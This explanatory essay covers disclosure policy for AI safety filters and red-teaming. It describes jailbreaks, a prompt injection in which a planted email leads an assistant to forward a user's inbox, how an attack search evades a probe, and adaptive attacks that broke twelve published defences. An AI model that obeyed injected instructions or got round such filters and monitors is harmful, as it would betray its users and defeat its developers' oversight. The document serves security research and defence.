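# Publishing AI security defences and inviting outsiders to break them

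## What is published, who is invited to attack it, and why secrecy is disputed

Developers of AI models use defences, which are measures meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking a model. A defence can be standing instructions, extra training, a separate program that screens the conversation, or a limit on what the surrounding software lets the model do. No known defence is perfect, so each developer has to decide how much to tell the outside world about its defences and whether to let outsiders try to break them. The argument over both decisions began with military ciphers in the nineteenth century, and AI developers have inherited its disagreements and most of its vocabulary.

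### Filters, attacks and two rates

A safety filter is a program, usually a trained classifier, that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. If a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, the filter should let the question through, but it should block a request for a nerve agent recipe. A safety filter that is itself a language model is called a guard model, and developers often release these for others to download. Deployed models seldom depend on one filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes the usual stack as a filter on the input, a guard model that classifies prompts or answers, sometimes a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words), and sometimes an intervention while the model is choosing its next word.

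A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer forbids. For example, someone whose request about a nerve agent is refused might reword it until the chatbot answers. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message tells the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces the weakness to the mixing of data with commands, an old fault in computing. Telephone networks fixed this by moving control signals to a separate channel from the voices, but language models have no second channel. Developers try to detect injected text, train models to give real instructions priority, or mark which text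 is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that these methods all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. TechRadar covered the agency's warning under the headline *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past a defence, but an "attack" can mean either a single attempt or a goal that the tester may attempt many times. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 forbidden questions ten times. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 of the questions, the rate is 5% by attempts and 40% by goals. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), published rates usually count goals, so a tester can raise the rate by trying more often. If a single try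 succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* is 1% and *K* is 392. The 392 is from a real comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which the new method scored 89% using the best of 392 answers to each question, while the older one scored 31% using a single answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 supposedly harmful questions from another study and put them to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, with no jailbreak at all. The original study had reported a 31% success rate for one plain try. Fifty tries at a setting that makes answers more varied gave 83%. (The judging programs differed, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

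A person, or more often a program, must also decide whether an answer counts as a successful attack. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time, and an automated judge correctly classifies about 80% of the answers from each. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, so it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%.

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. If it turns away 20 of 1,000 chemistry teachers asking harmless questions, the rate is 2%. An attack success rate means little without this figure, since a filter that blocks everything also stops every attack. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on both kinds of error and found that they balanced the two very differently. LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models blocked safe material far more often than they passed unsafe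 material, while PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones. When defences are stacked, their refusals also add up. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable layer of a seven-layer stack to block only 1% of a set of ordinary instructions, but still measured a false refusal rate of 83% for the whole stack.

### What a developer can disclose

The table runs from the least revealing disclosure to the most.

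| What the developer publishes | What an honest tester can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline results | Compare the claim with rival claims, if the developer states how it counted | Pick the weakest-looking product |
| A description of the method | Judge whether the design could work, and plan a test aimed at it | Skip the attacks that the design stops and concentrate on what it leaves open |
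| Test data | Rerun the test, and check whether the "harmful" questions are harmful | See what the developer checked and look elsewhere; reuse any working attack in the set |
| Code | Reproduce the numbers and find mistakes in the filter or the scoring | Find the same mistakes and keep quiet about them |
| Training data | Explain why the filter fails where it does; look for contamination, that is, overlap between training and test examples | Find the gaps, and train an imitation of the filter to practise on |
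| Trained weights (the numbers that make up the finished filter) | Run unlimited tests and inspect every internal score | Do exactly the same, unseen |

The order is approximate. A developer can release weights but keep the training data private, and a test set of working jailbreaks may help an attacker more than code would.

Headline results alone are weak grounds for trust. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Public test data lets readers check the results themselves, as the 160 questions show. The original study reported jailbreak success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for questions about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova's team could challenge that figure only because they could read the ten questions in that category. They judged that answering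 would clearly break the policy for one question and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

AI differs most from ordinary software in its dependence on training data. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it. A trained model's behaviour comes from its data, so the design alone is not enough to analyse it. Yet publishing the data may expose other people's private information and cause the developer legal trouble, and the weights can also leak some of the data.

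Releasing weights gives testers white-box access, which lets them inspect the system's internals, while testers with black-box access see only its answers. One layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack was a probe that, when shown a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, ranked them correctly 93% of the time. But it blocked nothing against a simulated attacker that could compute the probe's score for each candidate prompt, because the attacker's search steered every attack into the range of scores that the probe gives to harmless text. An honest tester needs the same access to discover this weakness.

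### Who may test

Publishing a defence and inviting outsiders to attack it are separate decisions. A developer can give one contractor the model's weights and tell the public nothing, or invite anyone to attack a filter whose design it never describes. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses, and that permission can be narrow or wide.

The narrowest form of invitation is to hire testers. Software companies routinely pay outside security firms to audit their products, and Hall and colleagues note that many commit in advance to publishing the auditor's report. Hired testers can see confidential material under contract, but the developer chooses the testers and usually the questions they investigate. In a somewhat wider arrangement, the developer invites applications, screens strangers for skill and good faith, and gives those it accepts more access than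 it would give everyone. This lets the developer avoid releasing a dangerous system to the public, but it also turns away some people who would have found flaws.

Contests let anyone take part without screening for a fixed period. In 1991, the security company RSA offered the public prizes for breaking its number puzzles, and people eventually claimed the prizes. The US standards agency NIST chooses ciphers through multi-round competitions. Each candidate's full description must be public, and anyone in the field may attack the cipher before people rely on it.

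The widest invitation lets anyone test at any time. It is often a standing bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, though a developer can also limit a bounty to a few weeks or to vetted applicants. An invitation does little good if testers risk a lawsuit or a closed account, so some developers add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. Hall and colleagues found that researchers who test AI are poorly protected in this respect. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find weaknesses, and developers have told some researchers to redact their findings.

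More testers try more kinds of attack, which matters because a defence can do well against one kind and badly against another. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack cut the share of forbidden requests on which their first attack succeeded from 74% to 3%. Testers who had only that method would have reported that the problem was nearly solved. Their second attack succeeded on 19% of the requests with a thirtieth of the search budget.

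### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The one now named after him is that the system must not require secrecy and, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Security must depend entirely on the key, a short secret that both correspondents share and that selects one scrambling out of many. In a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, the method is common knowledge and the key is the list of swaps. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10^26, possible lists.

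Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who cite Kerckhoffs's principle often forget his next requirement, that the correspondents be able to change the key at will. The two belong together because an army that loses a code book to the enemy can issue new keys by the evening, but would need a new method if it had depended on keeping the whole method secret. Petitcolas makes the general point that any secret is a potential source of a breach, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

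In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon turned the requirement into a working assumption that the enemy knows the system. He defended this assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe", and as realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

Both men were telling designers what to assume. Their rules don't require anyone to publish a design, or imply that hiding one is useless. Hall and colleagues grant that an attacker facing a well-built system of unknown design has more work to do, since the attacker must first learn how it works. They object to obscurity as the main protection, with nothing solid behind it. The approach they favour, which they call security by transparency, lets developers keep some details secret.

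### The case for openness

Hall and colleagues describe that approach as a hard-won consensus that rests more on decades of experience than on written proof. Park and Park (2026) concede this in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* and build a game-theoretic model to supply some of the missing theory.

The best-known argument for publishing is that more people looking means more flaws found. No one can build a perfect system, and hiding a system does not remove its flaws. Secrecy also changes how developers behave. Park and Park quote a complaint from 2004 that, before researchers began routinely publishing bugs, software companies denied that the bugs existed and did not bother to fix them. Customers bought the products believing they were secure. Vendors have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property, and Park and Park write that AI companies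 now use the same arguments to justify keeping models secret.

An honest researcher who finds a flaw has to choose whom to tell, and when. Full disclosure means telling everyone everything at once. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and the public later, after allowing time for a repair. The security field has mostly settled on some form of coordinated disclosure that ends in publication, so that everyone affected learns of the problem. This took years, during which companies responded to reports by calling in lawyers, and some still do.

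Security journals and conferences now routinely publish papers that report attacks, though these too were once controversial. Hall and colleagues defend such papers by arguing that the vulnerability is the flaw, not the paper, and that designers of other systems learn from the paper what to avoid. They add that a good attack paper has to offer insight beyond the attack itself, such as a repair. Kerckhoffs made a similar argument in 1883, when he demonstrated the weakness of one cipher after another in print. He insisted that this did not make him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies might exploit the same weaknesses.

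Their fullest example is anonymised data. For years companies and public bodies posted records online, including Netflix viewing histories, after removing the names. Critics' warnings that this was unsafe had little effect. Practice began to change only after researchers re-identified people in published data. Organisations became more reluctant to post such records, though they could not take back those already online, and theorists developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for calculating how much a release reveals.

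The AI field has begun to build systems for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many researchers did not know these systems existed, and many jailbreaks simply appear on social media.

### The case for holding back

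Publishing a defence can help attackers. Park and Park, who argue for openness, call this worry intuitive and "not wrong, either". An attacker who reads a description of a filter learns which approaches to skip, and one who has the weights can practise in private for as long as necessary, with nobody watching the logs or closing the account. An attacker also needs only one hole, while an honest tester has to find and report every important one.

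The cipher analogy also fails because Kerckhoffs's argument depends on a secret key, and a filter has no key. It is a single fixed procedure, the same for every user, and someone who has the weights knows everything about it that the developer knows. Shannon considered a cipher with only one possible key and concluded that it "has no secrecy", because the enemy and the intended reader then have the same information. The weights themselves make a poor secret, because a good secret should be small and, like a key, easy to replace. Replacing a filter takes data, training and a fresh round of tests, and the new filter may inherit the weakness of the old one. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

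Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone will repair the flaw. In ordinary software, the vendor usually does, by correcting the code and shipping an update. If the NCSC is right about prompt injection, a complete repair may not be possible, so delaying publication achieves less. Hall and colleagues report a suggestion by Sam Marks, drawing on Jeff Kaufman, that biosecurity is therefore a better model for AI than computer security. A biologist who publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous cannot count on anyone to fix the human body's vulnerability to it, so norms in that field are different.

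Even when a flaw can be fixed, the fix may reach only one company. The same jailbreak can work on many developers' models, and Longpre and colleagues found that the organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default. The finder has to notify each affected developer separately, through forms that require different information. Any developer the finder misses learns of the flaw when the paper is published, at the same time as attackers.

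A further difficulty is that once people know the measure behind a consequential decision, they start to game it, and it loses its value. Hall and colleagues say this problem has no good counterpart in computer security. A filter is largely such a measure, a score with a cut-off, so publishing it invites people to tailor what they write to the score. Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if someone studies it and the developer promptly fixes what they find. If nobody examines a published filter, publishing it helps attackers without benefiting the developer.

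## Whether openness helps honest testers more than attackers

Publishing a filter makes it easier for both honest testers and attackers to examine, so the effect depends on which of them do so. Park and Park know of no earlier rigorous analysis of this, theoretical or empirical. Data are scarce partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if it had been open. Park and Park use a game-theoretic model in place of such data, so their results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

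### How the model works

In one model, several hackers each choose one system to examine, or none. Every system contains a flaw. If an honest hacker finds it first, they report it so that the developer can repair it, but a malicious hacker exploits it or sells it to someone who will. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs *k*. Openness includes published code, good documentation, bounties and promises not to sue testers, since all of these lower the cost of examining a system.

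Each hacker has a skill level *s*, which the model converts into a weight *w*(*s*) that rises with skill. If *n* hackers examine the same system, hacker *i* finds the flaw first with probability

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / (*w*(*s*₁) + *w*(*s*₂) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)).

A hacker with weight 3 has a three-in-four chance of beating a single rival with weight 1. A hacker with no rivals always finds the flaw, so no system in the model is too hard to break.

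Honest and malicious hackers have the same distribution of skill, but malicious ones usually gain more from a flaw. In earlier research that the model draws on, an honest hacker who had declined to sell a finding called the sum involved "life-changing money". People who report flaws get at best a bounty or some professional credit.

The cost of examining a closed system, *k*, keeps some hackers away, which improves the odds for those who remain. If choosing the closed system raises a hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw by *d*, and the flaw is worth *V* to that hacker, the closed system is the better choice when *V* × *d* is greater than *k*. An honest hacker and an equally skilled malicious one face the same *d* and *k*, but *V* is larger for the malicious one. The malicious hacker will therefore choose the closed system whenever the honest one would, and sometimes when the honest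 one would not. As a result, malicious hackers make up a larger share of the people examining closed systems than of those examining open ones.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two equally skilled hackers are each honest with probability 3/4, and neither knows whether the other is honest. One system is open and the other is closed, and examining the closed one costs 1.5. A flaw in either system is worth 4 to an honest hacker and 10 to a malicious one.

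Suppose honest hackers always choose the open system and malicious ones the closed. Each hacker's rival is then on the open system with probability 3/4 and on the closed one with probability 1/4. Two hackers on the same system are equally likely to be first, so the chance of being first is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 on the open system and 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8 on the closed one. An honest hacker expects 4 × 5/8 = 2.5 from the open system and 4 × 7/8 − 1.5 = 2 from the closed one. A malicious hacker expects 6.25 from the open system and 7.25 from the closed one. Neither type wants to switch, so this is an equilibrium.

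An honest hacker finds the open system's flaw unless both hackers are malicious, so the probability is 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16. A malicious hacker finds the closed system's flaw unless both are honest, which gives 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. In the remaining 9/16 of cases, nobody examines the closed system and its flaw stays hidden.

Park and Park prove a similar result for two hackers whose skills vary. If a flaw is worth at least 2*k* to a malicious hacker, whoever finds it is more likely to be malicious in a closed system than in an open one. The example meets this condition, since 10 is more than 3. But the result counts only the cases in which somebody finds the flaw, which makes a large difference when the numbers change. The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes and the hackers adjust their choices.

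| Change to the example | Honest hacker finds open system's flaw | Malicious hacker finds open system's flaw | Honest hacker finds closed system's flaw | Malicious hacker finds closed system's flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Closed system costs 0.5 | 86% | 0% | 20% | 41% |
| Closed system costs 4.5 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Closed system costs more than 5 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
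| A flaw is worth only 4 to malicious hackers too | 74% | 25% | 18% | 6% |

At a cost of 4.5, malicious hackers choose the closed system only one time in five. Park and Park's condition still holds, because 10 is more than 9, and everyone who finds the closed system's flaw is malicious. Yet the closed system is about half as likely as the open one to have its flaw found by a malicious hacker, because hardly anyone examines it. Above a cost of 5, nobody examines it at all, so obscurity protects it completely. When a flaw is worth the same to both types of hacker, they behave alike, and a quarter of those who find a flaw in either system are malicious.

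The example also has an equilibrium in which one hacker always examines the open system and the other always examines the closed one, regardless of type. Each system then has a malicious finder with probability 1/4, so openness makes no difference. Park and Park's larger models rule this out by assuming that all hackers follow the same strategy, which is reasonable for strangers who cannot agree to divide the work. Their two-player proof seems to need the same assumption, although they do not state it there.

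### Larger crowds and small costs

The larger models have an uncertain number of hackers and let rewards vary within each type, with malicious hackers tending to gain more. A crowd removes most of the protection that the closed system got from neglect. If five hackers on average choose a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. With enough hackers, an open system is both more likely than a closed one to have an honest finder and less likely to have a malicious one. (The second half also requires that very large rewards be more common among malicious hackers.)

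Park and Park estimate how many hackers are enough when a fifth of them are malicious. If a flaw is worth twice as much on average to a malicious hacker as to an honest one, between 6 and 28 are enough, depending on the cost of the closed system and how much skill matters. If the malicious hackers' average reward is only about 5% higher, the range is 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper bounds, so the number needed is probably lower. A popular chatbot easily attracts that many people, but an obscure guard model may not.

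The proofs also require that examining an open system cost nothing for at least some honest hackers. Suppose ten equally skilled hackers are examining an open system. An eleventh would have a 1/11 chance of being first. With the rewards in the example, that chance is worth 0.36 to an honest hacker and 0.91 to a malicious one, so an entry cost of 0.5 would keep out only the honest hacker. As the number of hackers grows, any fixed cost eventually keeps out everyone except those with the largest rewards, on open systems as well as closed ones.

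Park and Park defend the condition by pointing out that people often discover flaws by accident, at no cost. They also think a small cost would change little with realistic numbers of hackers, but they argue for this without proving it.

### What disclosure teaches each side

In the model, openness only makes a system easier to examine. An older account by the legal scholar Peter Swire, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Swire wanted to reconcile two slogans, the security engineers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". In his account, disclosing the code of open-source software helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while disclosing military secrets does the reverse. When disclosure helps both sides a lot, he calls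 it information sharing, and when it helps neither much, the information is in effect already in the public domain.

He argues that computers usually differ from military bases because attackers can try them repeatedly. A hidden trap works well against an enemy who attacks once, but badly against hackers, who can easily try a firewall or mass-market program a thousand times and learn from each failure. Disclosure also helps defenders more when they are scattered strangers than when they belong to an army, which can brief them privately and order them to install a fix.

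Swire's scheme sorts cases but does not measure anything. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a comment on an early draft, praised the paper but called its model only "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors, such as how much an attacker learns from each attack, as high or low without giving them numbers.

### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer of them

Both accounts assume that it does some good when an honest tester finds a flaw. In Park and Park's model, the game ends when someone finds the flaw, and they treat everything after that as out of scope. They note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so the backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. They argue that this backlog would strengthen their result, since honest hackers gain less from reports that nobody acts on. But it would also make honest testers' finds less useful to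 everyone else.

The sharpest challenge to this assumption came from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, who considered a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it and the developer issues a fix, attackers read the announcement and attack the machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of these attacks *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody finds the flaw again, the cost is zero. If a malicious hacker does find it again, there is a period of secret exploitation, costing *C*priv, and then the flaw becomes public anyway. With *p* as the probability of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

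*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If secret exploitation of a flaw does a third as much damage as public exploitation, disclosing the flaw reduces expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery is above 3/4. Rescorla thought secret exploitation probably does less damage, because few attackers know of the flaw and using it widely soon reveals it.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in no particular order. The chance of rediscovering a given flaw then cannot exceed the share of all flaws that will ever be found. If searching were using up the supply of flaws, reports about one version of a program should become rarer as that version ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government index of known flaws, using one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. The fitted trends showed no significant decline for any of the four. When he grouped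 flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear downward trend. The data were noisy, and he claimed only that they could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, answered with cleaner data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prided themselves on security and full disclosure. He chose it as a favourable case for flaw-hunting. The index that Rescorla used often gave the wrong dates for when flaws appeared and were found, so Ozment traced each flaw through the history of the source code. Over 30 months, people found 39 flaws that were already in version 2.2. Ozment fitted ten models to the monthly counts, and two matched acceptably. Both implied that the supply of flaws was running down, with about 4 left by one estimate and 11 by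 the other. Ozment conceded that models in which the supply did not run down might also fit.

He later added a note saying that *Milk or Wine*, his 2006 paper with Stuart Schechter, superseded these estimates. With more data, they found that depletion began later and was slower than he had predicted, but reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code did decline.

Ozment also checked how often people find the same flaw independently. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft's security bulletins credited outside reporters for 182 flaws, and 14 of these (7.69%) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only finders who came forward while Microsoft was still working on a fix, which usually took less than three months, and malicious finders do not come forward. Rescorla himself had called the frequency of rediscovery an open question that needed more study, in a 2004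 mailing-list thread.

Ozment's figure shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but it does not overturn Rescorla's rule. If 7.69% were the whole lifetime chance of rediscovery, disclosure would be worthwhile only where secret exploitation did more than 12 times as much harm as public exploitation. The case for disclosure therefore depends on the true rate being much higher, or on benefits that the rule leaves out, such as pressure on developers. Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment makes companies write safer software. But Ozment reports an empirical comparison by Arora and colleagues in which immediate publication made companies more likely to issue a fix and quicker to do so, though it also increased the number of attacks.

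### Where safety filters fit

All these measurements come from ordinary software, mostly operating systems from around 2000, where a developer can usually remove a flaw by correcting a particular piece of code. OpenBSD's developers said writing and releasing a fix typically took about an hour, though Ozment found one Microsoft flaw that went unfixed for 758 days.

Some faults in filters are of this ordinary kind. For example, if the surrounding program forgets to send part of a conversation to the filter, a programmer can fix the code. But when a trained classifier misjudges a text, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can lower the score at which the filter blocks, which also blocks more harmless requests, or retrain the filter on similar attacks, which may introduce new errors elsewhere.

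How long such a repair lasts depends on what it covers. People can word a forbidden request in an enormous number of ways, so Rescorla's view that finding flaws barely reduces the number left is more plausible for filters than for operating systems. Blocking a universal jailbreak achieves more than blocking one wording, which does very little, provided that the new filter also stops close variants. Only testing can establish that. It would also be hard to measure whether finding flaws is reducing the number left, because the statistical models that Rescorla and Ozment used assume that the software stays the same apart from repairs, and an AI developer may replace both the filter and the model behind it within months.

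The harm from disclosing a flaw also depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Rescorla's *C*pub is large because owners of machines install fixes slowly, but a company that runs a filter on its own servers can switch every user to a repaired version at once. If it does so before the flaw becomes public, *C*pub is close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies disclosure. If it cannot repair the flaw, *C*pub is large and lasting. Downloaded copies of a guard model, like unpatched machines, keep the flaw until their owners update them. The most open form of release therefore also makes repairs hardest to deliver, which weakens one of the main arguments for openness.

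People who have downloaded a guard model are the scattered defenders Swire had in mind, and publishing a flaw may be the only way to reach them. A company that runs its own filter is more like an army, since it can brief its staff in private and order a repair. It gains from publishing mainly if outsiders report flaws that its staff missed. Secrecy gives the company little protection if attackers can send the filter many messages and learn from the refusals. It protects the company more if the company notices the attempts and closes the accounts.

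Park and Park's model assumes that honest and malicious hackers face the same costs, and this is the assumption that fits filters worst. To confirm that a filter has let through a working recipe for a nerve agent, an honest tester has to obtain the recipe, know enough chemistry to judge it, and store it. This may break the law or the developer's terms of service. An attacker who wants the recipe has no reason to care about any of this. Accidental discovery, which Park and Park rely on for their zero-cost condition, is also less likely with filters. Ordinary users often notice when a filter blocks a harmless question, but they seldom ask for nerve agents.

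Suppose that, in the worked example, rules about dangerous material reduce honest hackers' payoff from examining either system by more than 4. No flaw is worth that much to them, so they examine neither system. Malicious hackers ignore the rules and choose the open system, where each expects a payoff of 8.75, compared with 8.5 for the closed one. They find the open system's flaw with probability 7/16, and nobody examines the closed system. This is the original result with the two systems swapped.

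A developer can also make the costs unequal in the other direction, by keeping a filter closed to the public while giving vetted testers free access. Park and Park acknowledge that differences other than rewards between honest and malicious hackers could strengthen or weaken their results, but they do not model this difference in costs. In the example, if the closed system costs honest hackers nothing and still costs malicious ones 1.5, honest hackers choose it two times in three and malicious ones never do. An honest hacker then finds the closed system's flaw with probability 3/4. The open system has lost many of its honest examiners, and a malicious hacker finds its flaw with probability 3/8. The closed system is then clearly safer, provided the developer can tell which hackers are honest, admits enough of them, and repairs the flaws they report.

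## Published defences re-tested by other researchers

Park and Park had to assume how honest testers behave when a defence is open to them. Some evidence comes from researchers, who have attacked one another's published defences for about a decade. Most of the defences failed. The practice began with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows, and some of the same researchers later applied it to language models.

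### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A photograph of a cat might look unchanged to a person, but the classifier labels it a lorry. Testers fix in advance how large the alteration may be. On two common image collections the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. A defence's score is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging alterations they can within the limit. Some developers defend a classifier by training it on altered images. Others add a second classifier to detect and reject altered images, or process each image to remove the alteration.

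*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The developers claimed these would hold even against attackers with white-box access, but offered no mathematical proof. Working largely from released code, the three researchers defeated six of the defences completely and one partly, and they put their attack code online for others to check. They posted the paper in February 2018, before the conference had met. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they formally presented it at another conference three months after the first.

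The seven defences all disrupted the gradient, a calculation of how an image classifier's output would change if each pixel changed a little. Standard attacks depend on this calculation, so they stopped working when it failed or gave misleading results, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. A developer can easily mistake this for real strength, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) concedes that telling the two apart is not trivial. One warning sign is that a defence withstands white-box attacks but falls to black-box ones. A white-box tester should do at least as well as a black-box one, so the white-box attack was probably poor.

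In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences. The developers of these defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried to run adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works, but their attempts were too weak. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences of image classifiers that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Researchers in the field no longer consider breaking one defence worth a paper, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at a time.

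### A checklist, a standard attack and a ranking

In 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues responded to the failures with a checklist for developers. Among other things, they asked developers to state exactly which attackers the defence should stop, test it themselves with adaptive attacks, report its accuracy on unaltered images, and release the code and the trained model.

Athalye and colleagues had described some typical signs of the gradient fault to help others look for it. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), developers then began to treat five such signs as a complete test, and to declare a defence sound if it showed none of them. Popovic and colleagues studied defences that add random noise, and argue that the five signs do not cover every form of the fault, so a developer who finds none of them has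 not ruled it out.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack (2020) so that developers would not have to choose the attacks used to test their defences. It combines four automatic attacks and needs no adjustment, so two people who run it on the same classifier should get nearly the same result. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The same year, Croce and others launched RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. It tests every entry in a given list with the same images, attacks and limit on alterations.

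The ranking shows which of two similar defences does better against a known set of attacks, and anyone can rerun the comparison. It doesn't show how a defence will fare against other attacks, and a developer may unintentionally adjust a defence until it beats only these. The organisers foresaw this and invited outsiders to submit lower figures from adaptive attacks. Their original rules also excluded defences that behave randomly or adjust themselves while classifying, because AutoAttack is unreliable on those. In 2022 Croce and another group of colleagues had to test nine self-adjusting defences individually. However many attacks have failed to lower a figure in the ranking, a better attack may still do so.

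### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models could draw on this history, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judge in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these developers do even less adaptive testing than image researchers did ten years earlier. Many use a static set of known attacks that is the same for every defence. Others run general-purpose attack software on a small computing budget, without adapting it to the defence.

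Nasr and colleagues released the paper in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The fourteen authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and several smaller organisations. They built adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. For each defence, they chose the most promising attack from a small collection of methods, gave it ample computing power, and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attack had beaten the defence and not just the scoring program.

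The twelve defences belong to four families. Three work through the prompt:

- Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it.
- Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.
- RPO adds a passage that software has tuned to prevent harmful answers.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign rely on extra training with examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are safety filters, and all but Model Armor are small classifiers that anyone can download. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a different request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if any action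 occurs in both runs.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and similar tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the adaptive one. Each rate is the share of scenarios, not attempts, in which the attack succeeded, and the adaptive attack had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the column is labelled otherwise. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so it has only one set of results.

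| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
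| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

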